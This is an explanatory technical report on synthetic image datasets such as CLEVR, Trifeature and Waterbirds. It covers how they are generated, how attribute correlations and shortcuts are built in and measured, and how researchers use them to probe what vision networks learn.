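# Testing representation learning with CLEVR and other synthetic image datasets whose attribute correlations are controlled

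## What does a fully specified image dataset offer that photographs do not?

A fully specified image dataset is a collection of images drawn by a known program. The program sets what each image shows, for example a red cube on the left with a small metal sphere behind it. Each property that the program sets, such as shape, colour or position, is an attribute (many papers say "factor of variation"). Whoever runs the program therefore knows the value of every attribute in every image, and how often any two values occur together across the collection. Researchers use such datasets to test claims about what neural networks learn from images.

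The control applies only to the synthetic images, and whether a finding about rendered cubes also holds for photographs of birds is often an open question. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), which introduced a widely used dataset of this type, warned that accuracy on its images "is not an end goal in itself", since a hand-built system with full knowledge of that small world might do well there and fail everywhere else.

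### Claims about a representation

A neural network for images consists of layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer before it and computes new ones, called activations. The vector of activations at a given layer is the network's representation of the image at that layer. In most of the original CLEVR experiments, a network named ResNet-101 turned each image into 2,048 numbers. Nobody decided in advance what any of those numbers should represent. Training adjusts a network only to make its final answers correct, so researchers have to work out afterwards what information the intermediate activations carry.

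The most modest claim researchers make about a representation is that it contains an attribute, meaning that someone could read, for example, the object's colour off the vector. They usually test this with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the vectors while keeping the network frozen. A linear probe computes a probability for each colour as softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the vector and *W* and *b* are the only parameters the researcher fits. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) defines a feature as represented if a probe can extract it.

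Saying that the network uses the attribute is a stronger claim. Belinkov (2021) complained in *Probing Classifiers* that early work had largely assumed this, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a representation can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never use. To show that the network uses the attribute, a researcher has to change the image or the activations and see whether the network's answer changes too.

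Other claims concern how a representation encodes several attributes together. One is that the representation is disentangled, meaning each attribute has its own coordinate or subspace, so that a change of colour alters one part of the vector and leaves the part for shape unchanged. Otherwise, it is entangled. Another claim is that a network generalises to held-out combinations, which are pairings of attribute values that never occur in training, though each value does. For example, a network trained on red cubes and blue spheres might be tested on a blue cube. The two claims may be linked. Johnson and colleagues suggested that a network might need a disentangled representation to handle new combinations, which is a reasonable guess but still only a guess.

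### Shortcuts

The standard cautionary tale is Clever Hans, a German schoolteacher's horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes 102 tests in which the horse wore large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests where he could see the questioner, but in only 6% (two answers) of the 35 where he certainly could not. In the other 11, it was unclear whether he could see the questioner. Hans was reacting to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number.

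Pfungst's less successful earlier series is just as instructive, because it tested the same hypothesis with poorer control. The blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests he could not tell whether the horse had peered round the edge. Hans got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted such cases as tests without sight, which gives Hans a score of about 53% that could easily be taken as evidence that he could count.

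*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. Moons were also smaller. The network could therefore solve the task using at least three rules, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels. All three rules pass any test on images of the same sort, so such a test can't show which one the network learned. When the objects appeared in other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location.

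Birds and their backgrounds supply a more natural case. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a network that should recognise the bird can get by on the scenery. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset named Waterbirds to study this. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto water and 95% of the landbirds onto land. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the resulting training images:

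| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Classifying these bird images by background alone gives the right answer for 95% of them. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network on them, and its accuracy averaged 97.3% on test images with the same group proportions but was only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups.

Here the type of bird is the core attribute, which defines the correct label. The background is a shortcut attribute, which predicts the label in training but does not define it, so a model that relies on it fails once the correlation changes. In this report, an attribute correlation is any statistical dependence between two attributes across a dataset. Which attribute is core depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of classifying habitats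 with the same birds, where the background is core and the bird is a distraction.

Surveys disagree on whether a correlation's strength matters to this definition. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, call a correlation spurious only if the misleading attribute occurs with more than one label. *Navigating Shortcuts* objects that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, which seems right for present purposes. If every waterbird in training stands in front of water, the images fit "sort by bird" and "sort by background" equally well, and only the researcher's intention makes one of them correct.

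In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which bird type always matched the background. Its accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they placed the test birds on plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The representation therefore contained the information needed to identify the birds, but the network relied on the background when there was one. This network had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned a lot about birds there. However, the team found similar results on simpler composite images without this pretraining.

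### Why photographs leave the question open

An ordinary collection of photographs labels the main object but not pose, lighting, distance or most other attributes that vary, so researchers cannot tell how those attributes correlate with the label or with each other. Waterbirds, by contrast, is partly synthetic, since Sagawa and colleagues chose the backgrounds.

Some combinations of attributes are also scarce in photographs. Sagawa and colleagues ran a second experiment on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut attribute. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, and *Mind the GAP* counts 180 blond men in the test set. With 180 images, an accuracy of around 40% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues could include as many test images of landbirds on water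 as on land. They note that they could do this only because they controlled how the images were made, and they could not do the same for blond men in CelebA.

The hardest problem with photographs is that their attributes change together, as in CounterAnimal, a collection of unedited wildlife photographs. It sorts pictures of 45 kinds of animal by whether the background is usual for the species (polar bears on snow) or unusual (polar bears on dirt). CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, does worse on the unusual backgrounds, and the obvious explanation is that it relies on the background.

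Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by removing the backgrounds. CLIP's gap between the two sets fell from 15.0 points on the original photographs to 8.5 when every animal was cut out and set on grey. Over half of the gap therefore had some other source, probably that the animals on unusual backgrounds are themselves harder to recognise. The result also depends on how the background is removed. The grey version cropped each picture to the animal and enlarged it, which changes the animal's apparent size. When the researchers instead kept the background and marked the animal for a variant of CLIP that accepts such marks, the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points.

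In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) analysed the same photographs using a different method. They blocked groups of image patches inside a smaller version of CLIP, measured how much each group had supported the answer, and sorted the errors by whether the support came from the animal or its surroundings. CLIP got 32.1% of the easier set wrong and 46.6% of the harder one, but the share of errors they traced to the background was nearly the same in both, at 6.23% and 7.26%. In most of the errors, CLIP confused similar species. The sets also differed in pose, scale and viewpoint; the flamingos, for example, stand differently.

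The background accounts for a bit under half of the gap in the first analysis and perhaps a tenth in the second. The analyses used different versions of CLIP, which may explain some of the difference. We can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth, because no one knows all the ways the two sets of photographs differ, and the second estimate also depends on a method for explaining networks that itself needs testing against known answers.

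Researchers still use these photographs, with good reason, because they are real. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) makes the test as strict as it can be. In training, one species appears only on snow and a lookalike only on grass, and most of the test images swap the two. A model that relies on the background will fail. But failure is only weak evidence that a model relies on the background, because it may fail on the swapped images for any of the reasons above.

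### What a renderer adds

A renderer is a program that computes a picture from a description of a scene. It produces an image *x* = *g*(*s*, *c*, *e*), where *g* is the renderer, *s* is the shape of an object, *c* is its colour, and *e* is everything else in the scene, such as the position of the lamp. A photographer also gets an image, but has no list of the inputs and cannot run *g* again.

Because the researcher has the inputs that generated each image, the labels are exact and need no annotation. The researcher also chooses *p*(*s*, *c*), the joint distribution of shape and colour. For example, the training images can be 95% red cubes, while a balanced test set has *p*(*s*, *c*) = *p*(*s*)*p*(*c*), so that colour gives no information about shape. Setting *p*(*s*, *c*) to zero for one pair of shape and colour produces a held-out combination. Hermann and Lampinen created a dataset called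 Trifeature by drawing each combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours 100 times. From these 100,000 images they selected training sets with the correlations they wanted, which they note is impossible with ImageNet.

A fully specified dataset also provides matched pairs. *g*(*s*, *c*, *e*) and *g*(*s*, *c*′, *e*) show the same scene with one colour changed, so if the network's answer differs between them, the colour change caused the difference. Researchers can also use matched pairs to study the network's internal activations. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, to count black squares and rectangles on an empty background. They took pairs of images that were identical except that one lacked some of the objects, copied the activations for a single patch from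 one image's run into the other's, and checked whether the count changed.

The results clearly distinguish the information a network contains from the information it uses. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the patches that held objects, yet copying those activations from one image to the other in a pair did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but copying the activations could flip the answer from one to two or back. The test covered one network and 20 pairs of images, so it shows that such mismatches happen in both directions but not how common they are. It would hardly have been possible with photographs, because it needs two images that match everywhere except at the missing object.

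Editing photographs can provide part of this control. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from each of 33 ImageNet classes in front of 20 kinds of background. CLIP's accuracy fell by about 24 points on average, with almost no loss for some classes and a loss of more than 50 points for others. This is far closer to a controlled comparison than CounterAnimal, but there is no guarantee that the editing model changed only the background.

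The most common fully specified datasets range from flat shapes to photographs of real objects. The simplest are dSprites, which has white silhouettes that vary in shape, size, rotation and position, and Trifeature, which adds colour and texture. Shapes3D has rendered scenes of a single object in a coloured room, while CLEVR has rendered scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain surface, each with its own shape, size, material and colour. MPI3D shows a robot arm holding an object, in both simulated images and real photographs. A machine set the attributes for the photographs, so they keep much of the control of a synthetic dataset.

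## How does the CLEVR generator make an image?

CLEVR's images come from a Python script that controls Blender, a free 3D graphics program. Johnson and colleagues published the script along with the images, so other researchers can change the rules and render their own scenes. The script draws a random list of objects, finds room for them, checks that all of them are visible, renders the picture and saves a record of what is in it. The random draw makes the attributes independent, but the later steps weaken that independence slightly by discarding some of the draws.

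### Drawing and placing the objects

Every image starts from the same Blender file, which contains a ground plane, a camera and several lamps. The script first moves the camera and lamps by small random amounts. *NeRF-VAE* (2021), which introduced a model that builds 3D scenes from images, gives the camera's position before this jitter as (7.48, −6.50, 5.34). That is about 11 units from the centre of the scene and roughly 28 degrees above the ground.

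Next, the script picks how many objects to include, from three to ten. It gives each object a shape (cube, sphere or cylinder), a size (small or large), a material (shiny metal or matte rubber) and one of eight colours, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 types of object. It makes each choice independently, so a small red rubber cube is as likely as a large cyan metal sphere. If every number of objects is equally likely, the 100,000 published images contain about 650,000 objects, or nearly 7,000 of each type.

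The types of three objects can be combined in 152,096 ways even if we ignore the objects' positions, which is already more than the number of images. Testing a network on new CLEVR images therefore means showing it familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations.

According to *CLEVR Image Generation*, the documentation that accompanies the code, the script tries a random position for each object and accepts it only if the object's centre is far enough from the centres of all the others. The object must also be separated from every other object by a set margin, both from left to right and from front to back. Many of CLEVR's questions ask what is to the left of or behind something, and without this margin they would be ambiguous when two objects were almost level. If the script fails too many times to place an object, it deletes everything and starts the scene again.

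An object can still be hidden behind another. To check for this, the script gives each object its own flat colour, renders a quick version of the scene without lighting or shading, and counts the pixels of each colour. By default, every object must have at least 100 pixels. That is less than 0.1% of a published image, which measures 480 by 320 pixels, so an object can be mostly hidden and still be recorded with a full set of labels. The quick version shows which pixels belong to which object, but the script writes it to a temporary file and doesn't include it in the dataset.

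Blender then renders the real picture. On a Titan X, a fast graphics card of the time, a 320 by 240 pixel image took about four seconds, so 100,000 would take one card between four and five days. The script can divide the work among many machines.

### The scene record

For each image, the script saves a record in JSON, a plain text format that other programs can read. This is the record of one published scene, shortened and with rounded numbers:

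```
"objects": [
  {"shape": "cube", "size": "small", "material": "rubber",
   "color": "gray", "rotation": 18.8,
   "3d_coords": [-1.29, -1.97, 0.35], "pixel_coords": [127, 154, 10.8]},
  {"shape": "cube", "size": "small", "material": "rubber",
   "color": "brown", "rotation": 134.1,
   "3d_coords": [1.40, -0.08, 0.35], "pixel_coords": [285, 171, 10.2]},
  {"shape": "sphere", "size": "small", "material": "metal",
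   "color": "brown", "rotation": 68.3,
   "3d_coords": [-2.66, -2.24, 0.35], "pixel_coords": [84, 136, 11.6]}
],
"relations": {"left": [[2], [0, 2], []], ...}
```

The three pixel coordinates are the object's horizontal and vertical position in the image and its distance from the camera. The relations refer to the objects by number, starting from 0. The list for "left" shows that object 2, the sphere, is to the left of the grey cube, the grey cube and the sphere are to the left of the brown cube, and nothing is to the left of the sphere.

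Words like "behind" are ambiguous in ordinary English, so Johnson and colleagues defined them geometrically. They project the camera's viewing direction onto the ground, and one object is behind another if it lies further along that direction.

The record includes some details that the image doesn't show. The sphere has a recorded rotation of 68.3 degrees, but a plain sphere looks the same however far it turns, and a cube looks the same after every quarter turn. If a probe can't recover the rotation of CLEVR's spheres from a network's representation, that is because the rotation isn't visible in the image, not because the network failed to encode it.

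Besides exact labels, the records give each object's place in the image, which helps researchers find it in a representation. The best of the original CLEVR models, for instance, shrank each image to a square and turned it into a grid of 14 by 14 cells, with 1,024 numbers per cell. The grey cube's coordinates put its centre in the fourth column and seventh row, so that cell is the natural place to look for "grey" and "cube", although each cell also takes in a good deal of its surroundings. Researchers can also select images by their records, as Hermann and Lampinen did with Trifeature. Or they can rule out vision as the cause of a wrong answer by giving a question-answering system the record instead of the image, which Johnson and colleagues call "perfect sight".

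The scene records are incomplete for making matched pairs, in which two scenes differ in only one attribute. *Decomposing 3D Scenes into Objects via Unsupervised Volume Segmentation* (2021) rebuilt CLEVR's scenes in Blender to render them from additional angles. The scene data did not include the camera's position, so the researchers worked it out from the objects' coordinates relative to the camera. They drew new random positions for the lamps.

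A published image and an edited copy made in this way would differ in their shadows and highlights as well as in the edited attribute. Rendering both images again with the same lamps avoids the unwanted differences. The script can save a Blender file for each scene, which preserves the camera and the lamps. This option is off by default because a file can exceed 5 MB, and 100,000 files of that size would take up half a terabyte.

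Even in a clean pair, where only one object was edited, the images can differ outside that object. CLEVR's metal objects are shiny and reflect their neighbours, so if a red cube turns blue, part of the metal sphere next to it may turn blue too. If a network's answer changes between the two images, the network may have picked up the new colour from the sphere rather than the cube.

### Where independence is not exact

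Suppose *a* is the full list of attributes that the script draws for a scene, *p*(*a*) is the probability of drawing that list, and *A*(*a*) is the probability that a scene with those attributes passes the placement and visibility checks. If the script makes a fresh draw after each failure, the scenes that reach the dataset follow the distribution

*p*(*a* | kept) = *p*(*a*) *A*(*a*) / Σ *p*(*a*′) *A*(*a*′),

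where the sum runs over all possible lists *a*′. The attributes are independent under *p*(*a*). They remain so in the dataset if *A*(*a*) is the same for every list, but it can't be quite the same, because large objects need more room.

In the published scenes, a large sphere has a radius of 0.7 units and a small one 0.35, and the objects' centres lie within a square about six units wide. Ten large spheres take up about 15 square units of ground, in an area of about 36, while ten small ones take up less than four. *CLEVR Image Generation* describes a minimum distance between centres, but how close two centres can be also depends on the objects' sizes. Johnson and colleagues state that no objects intersect, and one published scene has two small objects with centres only 0.96 units apart. Two large spheres at that distance would overlap.

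A draw of ten mostly large objects is therefore more likely to fail than a draw of ten small ones. According to the documentation, the generator then places all objects again "from scratch". If that includes drawing new attributes, as seems likely from the wording, crowded scenes should contain slightly too few large objects. The effect is probably negligible for three or four objects. It can be measured from the records by comparing the share of large objects in ten-object scenes with the share in three-object scenes.

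The visibility check has a similar effect. A small object behind a large one is more likely to fall below 100 visible pixels than a large object behind a small one, so the dataset will have slightly fewer small objects behind large ones than expected by chance.

None of this affects colour or material. The script ignores both when it looks for a free position, and the visibility check replaces the object's real colour and material with a flat colour. *A*(*a*) therefore does not depend on them, and in the standard dataset they should be independent of shape, size and each other, apart from chance variation. This is reassuring for experiments that set shape against colour.

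Shape also affects how much of the image an object covers, and no sampling of the labels can remove this dependence. According to the published records, the centres of large cubes and large spheres are both 0.7 units above the ground, so the cubes are as wide as the spheres and their corners stick out further. From CLEVR's usual camera position, and ignoring perspective, a cube covers on average about twice as much of the image as a sphere with the same size label. A network could therefore tell cubes from spheres with some success by area alone, even though shape and labelled size are independent.

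Distance also affects how big an object looks. A small object at the front of the scene, 7.5 units from the camera, looks almost as big as a large one at the back, nearly 14 units away. To name the size correctly, a network has to take the object's position into account, and probably its shape.

### The questions and their bias

CLEVR was built to test systems that answer questions about images, and has about ten questions for each image. A network trained on these questions is exposed to correlations in both the questions and the images.

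Each question exists both as an English sentence and as a small program that computes the answer from the scene record. For "How many cubes are to the right of the sphere?", the program is

```
count(filter_shape(cube, relate(right, unique(filter_shape(sphere, scene())))))
```

The program runs from the inside out. It takes all the objects in the scene, keeps the spheres, checks that there is exactly one, finds everything to the right of that sphere, keeps the cubes and counts them. For the scene above, the answer is two.

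Johnson and colleagues wrote 90 templates for such programs, each with about four English phrasings, and a generator fills in the shapes, colours and other details. The generator checks the scene record as it fills in each detail and abandons choices that lead to a question unsuited to the image. For example, "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" has no single answer in the scene above, because two cubes are to the right of the sphere. If the scene had only one cube, the question would have an answer, but mentioning the sphere would be unnecessary.

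The generator then discards some questions with common answers (rejection sampling) until the answers to each template are about equally frequent. To test this, Johnson and colleagues trained a model that received only the question. When asked for an object's size, colour, material or shape, it did about as well as random guessing (50%, 12.5%, 50% and 33.3% respectively). But it correctly answered about 60% of the yes/no questions about whether something exists, compared with 50% for guessing, and 42% of the counting questions.

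Johnson and colleagues suspect that a model can guess the answers to existence questions from the questions' length. The arithmetic supports this. In a random scene with six objects, the chance that at least one is a red cube is about 23%, but the chance that at least one is a *large* red cube is only 12%. Every extra adjective makes "no" more likely. Rejection sampling balances the answers across each template, but the same template can produce questions with one adjective or three, so a model can still improve its guesses by counting adjectives.

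The generator can't spread the answers to counting questions evenly from zero to ten, because high counts of a particular kind of object are too rare. A ten-object scene, for example, would consist entirely of red cubes about once in 63 trillion draws. The sampler therefore only pushes the answers towards an even spread, and a model that always gave the most common answer for the question type was right 35% of the time. The better baseline is the 42% scored by the model that received no images. Two of the 2016 models that received images scored no better than that, and the best scored 52%. Without that baseline, one might have concluded that all the models with images had learned to count a little.

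A model can also answer some questions using an object's absolute position in the image instead of its position relative to other objects. To find "the purple cube in front of the yellow metal sphere", it may only need to look for a purple cube in the front half of the image. Because every question has a program, Johnson and colleagues could find these questions automatically. They replaced "in front of the sphere" with "in the front half of the image", reran the program and checked whether the answer stayed the same. When they excluded these questions, their best model did significantly worse at naming attributes, so it had probably relied on absolute position for part of its score, even though the objects' positions were random.

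### What the descendants change

The generator is easy to extend. A settings file lists the permitted shapes, sizes, colours and materials, and adding a shape requires only a Blender model. Another option limits the colours each shape can have. This option can be used to render CoGenT, a version of CLEVR in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and testing.

Several datasets derived from CLEVR use simpler scenes. AO-CLEVr shows a single object, labelled by its shape and colour, so no other object can limit its position or hide it. i-CLEVR, from *Tell, Draw, and Repeat* (2018), adds objects one at a time to match a series of written instructions, and keeps size and material fixed. It also requires every object in a scene to have a different combination of shape and colour, which makes the objects' attributes depend on each other. If one object is a red cube, only two of the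 remaining 23 combinations are red, so each other object's chance of being red drops from 12.5% to 8.7%.

Other versions move the camera. *NeRF-VAE* uses scenes of one to three objects, seen from six to eight units away and from a much wider range of angles than in CLEVR. *Decomposing 3D Scenes into Objects via Unsupervised Volume Segmentation* calls its rebuilt scenes CLEVR-3D and shows each one from the original camera position and two others, spaced a third of a turn apart. The researchers had to add a second backdrop because the original covers only the side that CLEVR's camera faces.

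Clevr-4 changes CLEVR's attributes to shape, colour, texture and the number of objects, with ten possible values for each. All the objects in an image share the same shape, colour and texture, so the same images can be sorted into ten classes in four equally valid ways, one for each attribute. CLEVR-Hans groups scenes into classes and makes an attribute in the training images a misleading cue to the class.

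The remaining descendants aim for more realistic or more complicated pictures. CLEVRTEX covers the objects and background with detailed textures, and Super-CLEVR replaces the blocks with vehicles made of separate parts. MultiShapeNet, which comes from the same work as CLEVR-3D, keeps CLEVR's camera and lighting but fills the scene with models of everyday objects. If a new object is too close to an earlier one, MultiShapeNet's generator removes it and samples a different object, whereas CLEVR's first tries other positions for the same object. The minimum distance depends on how wide the two objects are, so the generator rejects bulky objects more often, and the last ones added to a crowded scene will tend to be slim.

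## How is a correlation between attributes built in and measured?

CLEVR's script draws each object's shape and colour separately. To correlate them, a researcher can change the draw or take a lopsided selection from images that already exist. Take a set of 10,000 images, each showing one object that is either a cube or a sphere and either red or blue. The two shapes are equally common, and 95% of the objects follow the pattern that cubes are red and spheres are blue:

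| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | 4,750 | 250 |
| Sphere | 250 | 4,750 |

The task is to name the shape, so shape is the core attribute and colour is the shortcut attribute. Colour has a predictivity of 95%, meaning that a classifier using only colour would correctly label 95% of the training images.

### Three recipes

A matching rule produces this table. Every shape has a partner colour. An object gets its partner colour with probability *p*, and otherwise gets one of the other colours at random. With *k* colours,

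Pr(*c* | *s*) = *p* if *c* is the partner of *s*, and (1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1) if it is not.

Hermann and Lampinen made correlated versions of Trifeature this way, pairing the values at random (for example, triangles with red and trapezoids with orange) and varying *p* from 0.1 to 1. In CLEVR, the rule would replace only the step that picks each object's colour at random. The placement and visibility checks ignore colour, so each shape would keep its intended mix of colours.

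The same *p* can be a strong correlation or none, because the attributes are independent when *p* = 1/*k*, which is 0.5 for two colours but 0.1 for ten. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a dataset of clothing items pasted onto small photographs, with a coloured patch, a background or a tint that matches the class with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. With ten classes, even the weakest cue matches the class five times as often as chance. Hermann and Lampinen call *p* = 0.1 uncorrelated, presumably because Trifeature has ten colours, but each of their training sets uses only seven. If the mismatched colours come from those seven, the partner colour appears 10% of the time and each of the others 15%. This negative correlation is too slight to matter, but *k* should be the number of values in the training set.

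The second recipe deletes cells of the table, so some combinations of attributes never occur. CLEVR's `--shape_color_combos_json` option, described in *CLEVR Image Generation*, does this by reading each shape's permitted colours from a file. Johnson and colleagues made CoGenT this way, with two conditions. In condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan, and spheres can have any colour. Condition B swaps the lists for cubes and cylinders. The training set has 70,000 images, all from condition A, and each condition has a validation set and a test set of 15,000 images each.

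The documented file format lists colours without weights, so the 95% pattern requires two files. A researcher could render 9,500 single-object images with a file that allows only red cubes and blue spheres, then another 500 with a file that allows only blue cubes and red spheres. The combined set would match the table above, apart from small random differences in the number of cubes and spheres.

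For attributes with many ordered values, such as an object's size and the angle it is seen from, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, used a Gaussian band:

*p*(*c*₁, *c*₂) ∝ exp(−(*c*₁ − *αc*₂)² / 2*σ*²).

Pairs are most common along the line *c*₁ = *αc*₂ and become rarer with distance from it. A small *σ* gives a narrow band and a strong correlation, while an infinite *σ* makes all pairs equally likely. The team used *σ* values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and infinity, and drew the remaining attributes uniformly. For the line to run from one corner of the table to the other, *α* has to be the maximum of *c*₁ divided by the maximum of *c*₂. The paper prints this ratio inverted, which looks like a mistake, so anyone who copies the formula should check it.

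The band requires values that can be ordered. Träuble and colleagues also applied it to object colour, which has no natural order, by choosing an arbitrary one. In CLEVR, the band would suit an object's size and its distance from the camera if the settings file listed more than two sizes. The script would have to sample size and distance together before placing the object. Because the placement check rejects large objects more often, the correlation in the finished images would differ slightly from the one the formula specifies.

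A researcher can also leave the generator unchanged and select images from a balanced pool, as Hermann and Lampinen did with Trifeature. For the cubes and spheres, the pool would need 4,750 images in every cell, or 19,000 in all, of which 9,000 would go unused. At four seconds per image, rendering the unused images would take ten hours, but the same pool can supply every other strength of correlation.

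### Weak cells and empty cells

Though few, the 250 blue cubes and 250 red spheres make the training data favour shape over colour, because a rule that sorts by shape gets every training image right, while one that sorts by colour gets these 500 wrong. A network could still follow colour and memorise the exceptions. If *p* rises to 1, there are no blue cubes or red spheres, and the images no longer favour either rule, as in the version of Waterbirds where bird type always matched the background.

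Researchers who want a strong shortcut but a solvable task keep a few counterexamples in the training data. In the Square benchmark used in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), a network has to judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background agrees with it in 98% of the training images. In a set of 10,000, the other 2% would be 200 counterexamples, which an even split would divide into 100 bright squares on dark backgrounds and 100 dark squares on bright ones.

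Deleting a single cell has a subtler effect. If the training set has plenty of red spheres but no blue cubes, the red spheres rule out sorting by colour alone. But the rules "it's a cube if it has corners" and "it's a cube if it has corners and is red" still fit every training image equally well, and they classify a blue cube differently. Similarly, CoGenT's training spheres come in all eight colours, which is evidence that colour and shape can vary separately, but its training set has no red cubes and so doesn't determine how to label one.

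A Gaussian band gives every pair of attribute values a nonzero probability, but some pairs may be so rare that they effectively never appear. If *σ* is measured as a fraction of the attributes' range, a pair in the far corner of the table has 36% of the weight of a pair on the line when *σ* = 0.7, 4% when *σ* = 0.4, and about four millionths when *σ* = 0.2. Träuble and colleagues treat pairs this rare as having zero probability and use them to test networks on combinations they have never seen. Changing *σ* from 0.4 to 0.2 therefore strengthens the correlation and also effectively removes the counterexamples, so a difference in results between the two settings could come from either change.

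### How strong is the correlation?

For a table with two rows and two columns, the usual measure is the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient with the values coded as 0 and 1. It multiplies the two common cells, subtracts the product of the two rare ones, and divides by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

φ = (4,750 × 4,750 − 250 × 250) / √(5,000 × 5,000 × 5,000 × 5,000) = 0.90.

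When both attributes are split evenly, this is simply 2*p* − 1.

Mutual information also works for larger tables. It compares the actual frequency of each pair with the frequency it would have if the attributes were independent:

*I*(*s*; *c*) = Σ *p*(*s*, *c*) log₂ [*p*(*s*, *c*) / (*p*(*s*) *p*(*c*))].

The mutual information between shape and colour in the example of cubes and spheres is 0.71 bits. Before seeing the image, we are uncertain about the shape by one bit, and knowing the colour removes 0.71 of it. The figure for CoGenT's condition A is almost the same, 0.67 bits, if the script picks the shape first and then picks one of its permitted colours with equal probability. Yet a third of CoGenT's 24 combinations of shape and colour never occur, while all four combinations in the example do. You therefore can't tell from a single number for the strength of a correlation whether the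 dataset contains any counterexamples.

The ordinary correlation coefficient can miss a dependence entirely. Suppose objects come in three equally common sizes, and the small and large ones are red while the medium ones are blue. Size then determines colour, but the correlation coefficient between them is zero because the relation goes up and comes down again. Mutual information is 0.92 bits. Distance correlation also detects the relation, at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, give its formula as

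dCor(*x*, *y*) = dCov(*x*, *y*) / √(dCov(*x*, *x*) dCov(*y*, *y*)), with dCov(*x*, *y*) = √(Σ *A*ᵢⱼ*B*ᵢⱼ / *N*²).

Here *A* holds the pairwise distances between the *N* images in *x*, centred so that its rows and columns average zero, and *B* holds the same for *y*. The result is zero only if *x* and *y* are independent. Müller and Berens apply it to two parts of a network's representation, where *x* and *y* are vectors, but it also works for attributes. For the cubes and spheres it equals φ.

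All these measures also depend on the marginal frequencies, or how common each shape and each colour is overall. Waterbirds has the same 95% agreement as the example, but only 23% of its training images show waterbirds, and the mutual information is 0.54 bits instead of 0.71. A classifier that always predicted "landbird" would be right 77% of the time.

For this reason, a study that varies the correlation should keep the marginals fixed. Suppose a researcher starts with 2,500 images in each cell and strengthens the correlation by discarding all but 132 blue cubes. Cubes now make up 34% of the images instead of half. If the trained network calls too many blue cubes spheres, it may be relying on colour, or it may just have learned that spheres are more common. Discarding all but 132 red spheres as well would restore the balance, but would leave only 5,264 of the 10,000 images, and networks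 generally do worse with less training data. The matching rule avoids both problems when the shapes are equally common and each has its own partner colour. Müller and Berens also kept both attributes near 50/50 while placing 95% of their images in the two common cells. CoGenT keeps its marginals fixed because it splits the eight colours into two groups of four, so under the same assumption about the draw, each colour appears on one object in eight in both conditions.

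The Gaussian band, as written, does not keep an attribute's values equally common. In the middle of the range it extends to both sides of the line, but at the ends half of it falls outside the table. With eight sizes and fifteen angles, the smallest size would be a little over half as common as a middle one at *σ* = 0.2, and about four-fifths as common at *σ* = 0.7. Alternately rescaling the table's rows and columns until they all have the intended totals would correct this.

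### Matched, balanced and inverted tests

The correlation in the test images is a separate choice. A matched test set has the same correlation as the training set, a balanced one has none, and an inverted one reverses it, so that 95% of the cubes are blue. Three simple classifiers would score as follows:

| Classifier | Matched | Balanced | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only colour | 95% | 50% | 5% |
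| Reads only shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On the balanced set, following colour and guessing look the same. The other two sets separate them.

Real networks tend to fall between these rows. If a network has accuracy *a* on images that follow the pattern and *b* on images that break it, it scores 0.95*a* + 0.05*b* on the matched set, (*a* + *b*)/2 on the balanced set and 0.05*a* + 0.95*b* on the inverted set. A network with *a* = 99% and *b* = 60% would score 97%, 80% and 62%. Since *a* and *b* determine all three scores, it is clearer to report them directly. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) does this in its experiments with birds and faces, calling the two kinds of test image congruent and incongruent.

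Müller and Berens found a case where the balanced test did little to reveal that a network relied on a shortcut. They trained the network to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, using images selected so that the patient's sex agreed with the diagnosis 95% of the time. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with fluid above a random one without, so guessing would score 50%. The network scored 79% on the dataset's original test images, 79% on balanced ones and 46% on inverted ones. The first two scores could have come from a mediocre network that ignored the patient's sex. The original test set has whatever correlation the hospital's patients happened to have, so it is not a matched test set. In the same study's eye scans, where the shortcut was an artificial image filter, none of the original test images had the filter.

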